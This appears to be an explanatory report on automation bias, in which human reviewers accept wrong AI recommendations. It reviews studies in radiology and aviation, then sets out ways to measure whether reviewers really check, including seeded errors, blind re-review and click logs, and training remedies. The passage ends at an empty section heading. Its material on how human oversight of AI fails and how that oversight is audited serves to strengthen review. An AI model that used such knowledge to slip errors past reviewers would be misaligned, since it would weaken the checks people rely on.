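# Interventions against automation bias in human review of AI recommendations

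## Why reviewers accept wrong AI recommendations

Many organisations have a person review an AI system's recommendation before acting on it. For example, a radiologist checks a scan that software has marked, or a moderator rules on a post that software has flagged as hate speech. Reviewers are meant to catch the system's mistakes but often miss them. One reason is what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking out and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among clinicians who use decision software.

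A clerk who reviews supplier invoices might see a scanned invoice, an AI system's recommendation to pay £4,180, and an "Approve" button on her screen. To check the recommendation, she would have to open the purchase order, compare quantities and prices, and look up what the warehouse received. That would take about three minutes, while pressing the button takes a second. If the supplier has billed for twelve units but delivered ten, and she approves the payment, she makes a *commission error*, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. The system also puts a red flag on invoices that look fraudulent. If she misses a fraudster's change to the bank details because the system didn't flag the invoice, she makes an *omission error*.

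Two rates describe how a reviewer uses the system's recommendations over many invoices. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts, and *underreliance* is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. If the system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 invoices and she accepts 15 of those 20 recommendations, her overreliance is 75%. If she also rejects 49 of the 980 right recommendations, her underreliance is 5%. Both rates can be high at once, since a reviewer who isn't looking closely can accept wrong recommendations and still reject right ones.

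### How checking lapses

One explanation is that people tend to think as little as they can get away with, and a recommendation gives reviewers an answer before they have started looking for one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, links automation bias to this habit and to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, a clerk who has just read that an invoice matches its order will look for the lines that match.

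Reviewers seem to accept more AI recommendations, both right and wrong, when rejecting one takes even a little more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, though the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others, assigned at random, also had to type in the right value. The workers who had to type accepted more of the wrong figures, but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers.

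Reviewers may also accept wrong recommendations because their attention is divided, as when a clerk approves a bad invoice while answering the phone. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They found that people supervise these systems less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. They call this complacency, and found it in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove it. They argue that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes and isn't purely a mistake in weighing evidence.

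Competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. People who have only one task show it too, according to an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that Romeo and Conti draw on. The difficulty of verifying the automation's output matters more, so putting the purchase order next to the invoice would help the clerk more than relieving her of other duties.

The remaining explanation fits the word "bias" less well, because it makes the reviewer's behaviour look sensible. If the system is nearly always right, most checks find nothing. When 2% of recommendations are wrong and each check takes three minutes, the clerk needs two and a half hours, on average, to find one error. If the supplier improves the software until only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, each error takes her 50 hours to find. She may never have done this calculation, but she learns from weeks of fruitless checking that another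 check is unlikely to be worth her time.

Even a clerk who checks every invoice has reason to defer to a system that is more accurate than she is. Suppose that, working alone, she judges 95% of invoices correctly, that each invoice is either payable or not, and that her mistakes are independent of the system's. If the system is right 80% of the time, then in 10,000 invoices there will be 1,900 where she is right and it is wrong, and 400 where she is wrong and it is right. She should trust her own judgment when they disagree, because she is right in 83% of those cases. If the system is right 99% of the time, those counts become 95 and 495, and she is right in only 16% of disagreements.

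Unless the reviewer can take a second, closer look, deferring to the system is the better choice each time. But the 95 cases in which she wrongly defers are nearly all of the system's 100 errors, and she had spotted every one of them before deferring. Rare errors are therefore the hardest to catch, because the reviewer has little reason to look for them, little practice at recognising them, and good grounds to doubt herself when she finds one. Deferring may be reasonable for her, but it is useless to her employer, who already has the system's answers and is paying her to catch the wrong ones.

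Higher accuracy also increases trust, as Romeo and Conti note, but it is unclear how quickly. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this made no real difference to how people handled the other seven. Other researchers have found that early experience with a system strongly shapes later use. Ten figures may be too few for people to develop trust or distrust in a system. People's existing opinions did matter in the greenhouse gas task, where workers who thought well of AI accepted more of the wrong figures.

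Reviewers may also accept a wrong recommendation after checking it. The workers caught 82% of the planted errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Some workers presumably checked carefully and still couldn't recognize the error. People also defer to other people in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under either label.

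### How large the effect is

The best-known measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented the suggestions as an AI system's. They made the first ten correct, which made the system seem reliable, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

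| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was right, but when it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a case look more serious than it was. Readers also sped up over time, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They may have been checking less, or they may just have got used to the software.

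These figures compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, and include no unaided readings, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the help of good advice. The study is more than three years old and used a simulated system. Sánchez points out that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The lack of stakes may have made the radiologists careless, while the high error rate may have given them more chances to grow suspicious than a real system would. The experiment shows that radiologists can be badly misled, but it didn't measure how often this happens in a working clinic.

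In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English health service's breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read the same cases with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. These misses are omission errors. Eye-tracking recorded fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI than without, which fits the attentional account, though the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

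On healthy cases that the system wrongly marked as suspicious, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers found suspicious unaided but only two found suspicious with AI, even though the system had put three marks on it. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms. If so, a missing flag is the greater danger in this kind of work. The study had ten readers, and the system was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, so it is too early to rely on the exact numbers.

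Experience protects people in some tasks more than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. However, these results rest on 30 readings per group, and in the larger mammography experiment, very experienced readers were also affected.

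Part of the automation bias seen in laboratory studies may be ordinary corner-cutting by participants with nothing at risk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, who had no stake in the answers and good reason to hurry. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this kind. This does not mean professionals are immune, given the radiologists' results, and some professional review jobs come to resemble piecework.

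The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In one experiment cited in the report, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions the chatbot suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, and a designer can change the last two.

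### Training and forcing functions

Most of the remedies are either debiasing training or forcing functions. *Debiasing training* is instruction or practice before the work to make reviewers check more or check better. The clerk might spend a morning learning which invoices the system tends to misread, then practise on a batch with planted errors. A *forcing function* is a design feature that requires a step during the work before the reviewer can complete an action. The approve button might stay disabled until she has opened the purchase order, or the system might hide its recommendation until she has entered her own figure.

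Training and forcing functions rest on different assumptions about why reviewers accept wrong recommendations. Training makes sense if reviewers don't know how the system fails or can't recognise a failure when they see one. It has less to offer a reviewer who knows the system errs but has decided that checking isn't worth the time. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. A forcing function doesn't rely on the reviewer's memory or motivation, because the required step comes up in every case it covers, but it does have to be the right step. Beck and colleagues required a corrected value only from people who rejected a figure, which made accepting easier than rejecting.

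Either remedy is meant to catch more wrong recommendations without losing right ones. Dratsch and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, say that radiologists would ideally take the AI's suggestion where it is better than their own and ignore it where it is wrong. Good advice can help a lot. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard reading. The radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, advice with those effects does more good than harm as long as it is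 right more than about 26% of the time.

A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious can therefore do net harm. Suppose a new rule leads the invoice clerk to catch ten more of the 20 errors in her 1,000 invoices, but also to reject another 5% of the 980 correct recommendations. The company stops ten bad payments and delays 49 good ones. The rule may be worthwhile if the ten are large frauds, but not if they are small overcharges and suppliers are waiting for the 49 payments.

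## Measuring whether reviewers check

Organisations can wrongly believe that their staff check an AI system's recommendations. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought a person made the decision with the tool's help, when in practice they were leaving the decision to the tool. Such an employer won't know it needs a remedy unless it measures how reviewers perform before anyone changes the process. It also needs this baseline to find out later whether a remedy worked.

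### The reliance table

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so every decision belongs in one of four cells. Here are the cells for a team that reviews 10,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| AI wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 9,842 | 158 | 10,000 |

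Overreliance is 140 ÷ 200, or 70%, and underreliance is 98 ÷ 9,800, or 1%. The *detection rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. It always equals 100% minus overreliance.

The detection rate is hard to interpret without underreliance, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Hofer and Schwaninger, who study airport baggage screening, recommend measures that combine the two, such as d′, over the detection rate alone. Here, d′ is z(detection rate) − z(underreliance), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The team in the table scores 1.8, while a team that caught 90% of the errors but also rejected half of the right recommendations would score only 1.3.

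### Why the acceptance rate misleads

The *acceptance rate*, the share of all recommendations that reviewers approve unchanged, is the easiest figure to collect because nobody has to find out which recommendations were right. The team in the table accepts 98.4%. A second team that also rejects 1% of the right recommendations but catches 90% of the wrong ones would accept 9,702 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, or 97.2% of the total. The first team lets through seven times as many errors, yet the two acceptance rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points.

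The arithmetic explains why. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, o is overreliance and u is underreliance, then

acceptance rate = (1 − e)(1 − u) + e × o

When e is 2%, going from catching every error to catching none raises the acceptance rate by only two percentage points, and a small change in underreliance can hide that difference. If the first team wrongly rejected 2.2% of the correct recommendations instead of 1%, it would also accept 97.2%. A team that ignored the evidence and rejected 278 recommendations at random would have the same acceptance rate, but would catch only about six of the 200 errors.

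How often people agree with an AI is a weak measure of whether they check its recommendations, but some researchers have used it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported this figure, and they point out that it can't show whether people agreed with the AI in the right cases. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because even a careful reviewer will routinely agree with a system that is right 98% of the time.

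The acceptance rate can still show that reviewers are missing errors if the organisation knows the system's error rate. The team in the table accepted 9,842 recommendations when only 9,800 were right, so it must have accepted at least 42 wrong ones, and its detection rate can't be above 79%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes a similar comparison of the override rate with the measured error rate. But once reviewers learn that managers watch the override rate, they can satisfy them by rejecting a few recommendations a day for trivial reasons. Under the ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, organisations should log the reasons for each override, which makes such rejections easier to spot.

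### Re-reviewing past decisions

Filling in the table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In a blind re-review, a second person decides a random sample of cases from the evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The re-review covers errors the system actually makes and also measures underreliance. If the first reviewers decided the sampled cases before they knew about the re-review, it can't have changed how they worked.

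The drawback is the time required, because real errors are rare. A random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations would contain about 20 errors. Re-reviewing all 158 rejections and 1,000 of the acceptances is more efficient, and takes about 58 hours at three minutes each. The second reviewer should find the 60 errors that the team caught and about 14 that it missed, which implies roughly 140 missed errors among all the acceptances. Because the sample contains so few missed errors, chance alone could put the estimated detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

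The second reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. If an error depends on an obscure tax rule that neither clerk knows, the re-review will record the mistaken approval as correct. A panel of experts with extra evidence is a better judge, where the organisation can afford one. Managers can make the results look better by picking easy cases, and colleagues can do so by judging each other leniently. Fixing the sampling method in advance and hiding the first decision from the second reviewer guard against these problems.

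### Seeding errors

A *seeded error* is a recommendation that the organisation knows to be wrong and places in the queue to measure the detection rate. Nobody has to search for seeded errors, so 100 of them take about five hours of review, while finding 100 real errors at an error rate of 2% would take 250 hours.

**Choosing the errors.** The best seeded errors are copies of mistakes the system has made, in roughly the same proportions. The mix of errors largely determines the result. For example, the workers who checked greenhouse gas figures for Beck and colleagues would have scored more than twice as high on a test with only typing mistakes as on one with only reporting-rule errors. The organisation should therefore report the detection rate for each type of error.

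Errors that people invent tend to be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) first tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, but the models found them so readily that the test was useless. Making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, observes that omissions may be especially difficult for people to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Some of the invoice clerk's seeds should therefore be fraudulent invoices without the red flag, which test for omission errors.

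Planting matching cases in which the recommendation is right also helps, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests. These cases measure underreliance and stop reviewers from assuming that anything that looks like a test must be wrong.

Airports put fictional threats into 1% to 4% of bags. At 1%, a team that handles 10,000 invoices would see 100 seeded errors. These should reach every reviewer and arrive at random times, because detection can vary within a shift. A newsletter from the security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when their workload was high. Seeding only the start of a shift would not have revealed this drop.

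The main danger of planting a false recommendation, or "seed", is that a reviewer approves it and the organisation pays it. The safest seeds are copies of closed cases that carry a hidden tag, with the payment system set to block anything with that tag. The organisation should test the block before it plants the first seed. If it alters a live case instead, it has to restore the AI's original recommendation afterwards and ask for a new decision. It should also remove seeds from its accounts and from any data it uses to retrain the AI.

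**Deciding how many.** The margin of error for a detection rate p measured on n seeds, at 95% confidence, is about

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 100 seeds and a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is plus or minus 10 points. Halving it takes 400 seeds. Comparing two periods takes more seeds than estimating a single rate. If a team catches 50 of 100 seeds before a remedy and 60 of 100 after it, the difference could easily be luck. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60% requires about 390 seeds in each period. If ten clerks share 100 seeds, each clerk's score has a margin of about 30 points, which is far too wide for a performance review.

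### What airports have learned

Airport security has the longest experience with seeding, which is known there as *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the threat was fictional, and if it was, she inspects the bag again without it. The system records each hit and miss.

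In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To check whether the scores were valid, they compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in projection score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues had examined two smaller data sets and found a moderate correlation in one and none in the other.

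The projected-threat scores were better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the projected threats. One reason may be that some projections look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some images the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

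Visual glitches seem to explain little of the gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers estimated that without badly aligned threats, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. They did not estimate the effect of implausible hiding places, which could be larger. For an invoice team, the equivalent of the gun on the purse is a £4,180 bill that the AI has read as £41,800, which is more obvious than what a fraudster would choose.

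Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projections it takes to tell screeners apart with a given *reliability*, the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). This formula fitted their data well. On average, screeners had to see 125 projections each for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. They needed 214 for 0.8, the recommended minimum when the score has consequences such as compulsory retraining.

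The number of projections per screener needed to reach 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because hit rates had climbed so high that screeners barely differed. Screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned the images, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, *Covert Testing*, describes the same pattern in live tests, where officers learn to discover the testers' methods and the testers then devise harder ones.

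Institutions can also undermine the measure. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that some airports had not reported projection results that the security agency required. GAO also reported that the security agency considered the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable. A team that runs its own seeding and grades itself could also leave out bad weeks.

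Baggage screeners search images themselves, and those in the four-year airport study had no automated explosive detection to agree or disagree with. The evidence for seeding is therefore strong for visual search but much weaker for the review of AI recommendations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using seeded flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and says that no one has yet published such a test of those reviewers. It cites as precedents airports and the clinical laboratories that must process samples whose results the tester knows and the laboratory doesn't.

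### How seeding changes the work

Seeded errors raise the error rate that reviewers experience. If the invoice system is wrong 2% of the time, adding 100 seeds to 10,000 invoices brings the rate to about 3%. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 invoices, the same 100 seeds multiply the rate by eleven. A clerk who checks everything then finds an error about every four and a half hours instead of every 50 hours. This gives her more reason to keep looking, and visual search experiments have shown that people are better at finding things that appear often.

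Airports use threat image projection partly to keep screeners alert. This effect complicates measurement, because the detection rate on seeded errors describes reviewers who see more errors than they otherwise would and know they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that this knowledge plausibly makes such tests overstate real detection. The organisation also cannot assume that reviewers will stay alert if it stops seeding errors after the baseline.

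Evaluators can keep the seeding rate and the mix of errors the same before and after a remedy, so that any boost from seeding affects both measurements. Re-reviewing decisions made before the seeding began gives a rough estimate of that boost. When the system's true error rate is very low, a smaller number of seeded errors spread over several months distorts the work less than a hundred in a week, though the baseline takes longer to establish.

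Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Screeners may assume that a bag is safe when the system tells them it contains no projected threat, although that message should make them search harder. An invoice clerk who sees "this was a test" after every seed she rejects could start to treat her other rejections as false alarms. Sending results at the end of the week avoids this but slows learning.

### Time and click logs

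Software can record how long a reviewer spends on each case and whether she opens the evidence. These logs cost little and cover every decision, but they are much better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If checking an invoice properly takes three minutes, a clerk can check at most 160 in an eight-hour day. If she approves 800, she has properly checked no more than a fifth of them. If she never opened the purchase order, she can't have compared it with the invoice.

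The time someone spends reviewing doesn't reliably indicate how well they checked. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people using a new interface for checking the work of AI agents found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An evaluator could have mistaken their shorter review times for carelessness, or their reported confidence for better checking.

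Click logs have a similar weakness, because they can make reviewers look diligent even when their checks are unsuited to finding the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran generic checks and felt confident, but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because the checks weren't suited to revealing them.

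Both kinds of log are easy to game. A reviewer can leave a case open without working on it, or open the purchase order and close it unread. She has a strong incentive to do so if her bonus depends on the log, so these records work best when managers use them in the background to decide where to re-review. Median times are more useful than averages, which a few very long pauses can distort.

### Misled, or unable to tell?

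A low detection rate doesn't show why reviewers accepted the AI's errors. Some may have spotted the error and then deferred to the AI, while others would have got the case wrong without it. To distinguish the two, the organisation needs to know what reviewers would have decided unaided.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 physicians and medical students in Sweden diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants then diagnosed the photographs again in a new order, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made three of the 21 suggestions wrong. On those three photographs, 585 of the 777 answers (75%) were wrong after the participants saw the suggestion. In 411 of the 585, the participant had also been wrong the first time, so the suggestion did not necessarily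 cause the error. In the other 174, the participant had changed a right answer to a wrong one, which happened to 54% of the 322 answers that had been right at first.

The unaided answers also show that the three photographs were harder than the rest. Participants got 41% of them right without help, compared with 67% of the others. When a participant's unaided answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, the participant switched to the right diagnosis only 51% of the time.

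*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some researchers skip these details and ask only whether people with AI outperform people without it. The Swedish test succeeded by that standard, since overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. But accuracy on the three photographs with wrong suggestions fell from 41% to 25%, and the fictitious system alone would have scored 86%.

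An employer can run a version of this test by giving half of its reviewers a set of seeded cases with the AI's recommendation and the other half the same cases without it, then swapping the groups for a second set. A separate session is better than the live queue, where asking for an unaided answer first would change how people review. If the reviewers miss the errors even without the AI, they need better evidence or more knowledge, and a rule that makes them look for longer is unlikely to help. If they catch the errors alone but miss them with the AI, the problem is how they use its recommendations.

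## Training reviewers to resist automation bias

If reviewers catch errors when they work alone but miss them once they see the AI's recommendation, training looks like an obvious first remedy, since nobody has to rebuild the software. But "training" can mean anything from one sentence in a briefing to several days of practice. Researchers have tested four kinds:

| Training | What the invoice clerk gets | How it might help |
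|---|---|---|
| Warning | A briefing on people's tendency to follow software too readily | She notices the tendency in herself and corrects for it |
| Instruction to verify | A rule that she must compare every invoice with its purchase order | She stops treating the check as optional |
| General AI course | Several hours on how AI models work and how to judge their output | She forms a realistic idea of what the system can do |
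| Practice with failures | A batch of invoices on which the system makes mistakes, with feedback on those she missed | She learns what a failure looks like and expects more of them |

Practice has the best evidence, though most of it comes from laboratory experiments with engineering students. The evidence for the other three is weaker, and some of it suggests they have no effect.

### Warnings and instructions to verify

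*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. The pilot used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge had entered its red zone or the aircraft had passed a waypoint, and told the pilot which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch any error by looking at another part of the screen.

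Skitka told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's instructions, and another third that they must. The remaining third also heard that they must check every instruction, but first learned that people rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Crews in the "could check" group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions (64%), against 3.31 (55%) in the "must check" group and 2.59 (43%) in the group that also got the warning. What crews were told did not affect omission errors, and they missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction affected either kind of error.

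*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the journal article on this work, likewise reports that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. However, the experiment gives only weak evidence that the warning itself helped. The warned crews also had to verify, so the fair comparison is with the other crews who had to verify (a mean of 2.59 against 3.31). With 32 crews in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance (p is about 0.14 on a simple t-test). The article reports the gap as statistically significant, but its F statistic of 12.80, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, looks too high, since the reported means and standard deviations imply about 3.8. There is better evidence for the larger gap, between 2.59 and the mean of 3.84 for crews given a mild reminder, but it shows only that a warning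 and a firm instruction together worked better than the reminder.

Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave professional aircrews explicit training about automation bias and display prompts to verify, and found no effect from either. The crews also showed "phantom memory", in which pilots who have responded to a false engine-fire warning remember other signs of a fire that their instruments never showed. These pilots believe they have already checked the warning, so an instruction to verify it can't do much.

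Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's experiment is consistent with this, because although training led students to follow fewer wrong instructions, they still followed 43% of them and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The conclusion is a fair summary of what warnings and instructions have achieved, but it is too broad if it also covers practice, because Manzey's own laboratory has found that practice with failures can prevent many errors.

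Warnings may achieve so little because people already know that the aid can be wrong. In another experiment in the NASA report, 80 students did a longer version of the task, half of them with the aid. Those who had it thought that about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, but they may have thought this because they had caught more.

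In the same experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups could read the gauges, but the students with the aid had stopped watching them. A warning may help less with these omissions than with wrong instructions. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen reminds them of the warning.

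A warning also gives the invoice clerk no additional reason to check. Experiments on accountability have tested a different remedy, which is meant to give her one.

### Practice in which the system fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. (They later excluded one student for ignoring the instructions.) The system ran by itself until a part failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to fix it. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks.

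All the students first spent a session learning to find and fix faults by hand. Before the students used the aid, the researchers told them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and an experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

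The real test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last one. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures didn't notice the fault in time, compared with 18% (two of eleven) of those who had experienced failures in practice. The groups were very small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

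At the second missed alarm the gap had almost gone, with 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missing the fault. The unpractised students seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from practice. Practice let students learn this before a mistake could do any harm, which matters a great deal in jobs such as radiology, where missing a cancer can harm a patient.

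The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students accepted it, with no real difference between the groups. Students who had practised with missed alarms looked at more readings than the other group while the aid was silent (19 clicks a minute against 14). But once it had given a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it.

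Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which the aid instead gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who saw these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that failures might occur, but they didn't look at the system any more often when the aid was silent. In both experiments, students became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

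Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation to test how one false diagnosis affects later work. Their 88 engineering students had all passed a test on diagnosing faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them always to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It was then right either five or twenty times in a row before it was wrong again. Of the 44 students with the early failure, 2 (5%) accepted this last diagnosis, compared with 9 (20%) of the 44 without it. This is the best evidence that experience of failures reduces commission errors, though it rests on eleven mistakes in total.

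### Matching practice to the errors

These experiments suggest that practice on misread totals will teach the invoice clerk to check totals, but not to look for fraud on invoices that the system hasn't flagged. Her practice batch should therefore cover every known type of system failure, including failures to flag. Bahner and colleagues likewise conclude that operators need to experience the failures of each automated function.

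Ordinary work is a poor source of practice because failures are too rare. If the clerk practises on 60 ordinary invoices and the system is wrong on 2% of them, she has a 30% chance of seeing no errors, and she will almost certainly not see every type. The trainer has to add errors, and can model them on the seeded errors that the organisation uses for measurement. They shouldn't be the same ones, though, or a later test will partly measure her memory.

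Adding errors may also lead the reviewer to reject good recommendations. If the system is wrong on ten of the 60 practice invoices, she may start work expecting it to fail on one invoice in six. Telling her the true error rate or including awkward but correct invoices might help. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often their students rejected correct diagnoses, so the size of this problem is unclear.

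Practice should also address the reason for the error. Reichenbach and colleagues examined the eleven students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but when asked what the readings had shown, four couldn't answer correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was well below normal. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

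Reminding a clerk to open the purchase order won't help if she already opens it but doesn't take in its contents. Having her state the contents before she learns whether the invoice was right may be more useful, because she would find out when she hasn't taken them in. None of these experiments tested this, so it is a suggestion to test.

Reviewers who don't know enough to recognise an error need lessons in the subject. An accounts team that keeps missing a particular tax error will get more from an hour on the relevant tax rule than from one on automation bias.

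### General courses on AI

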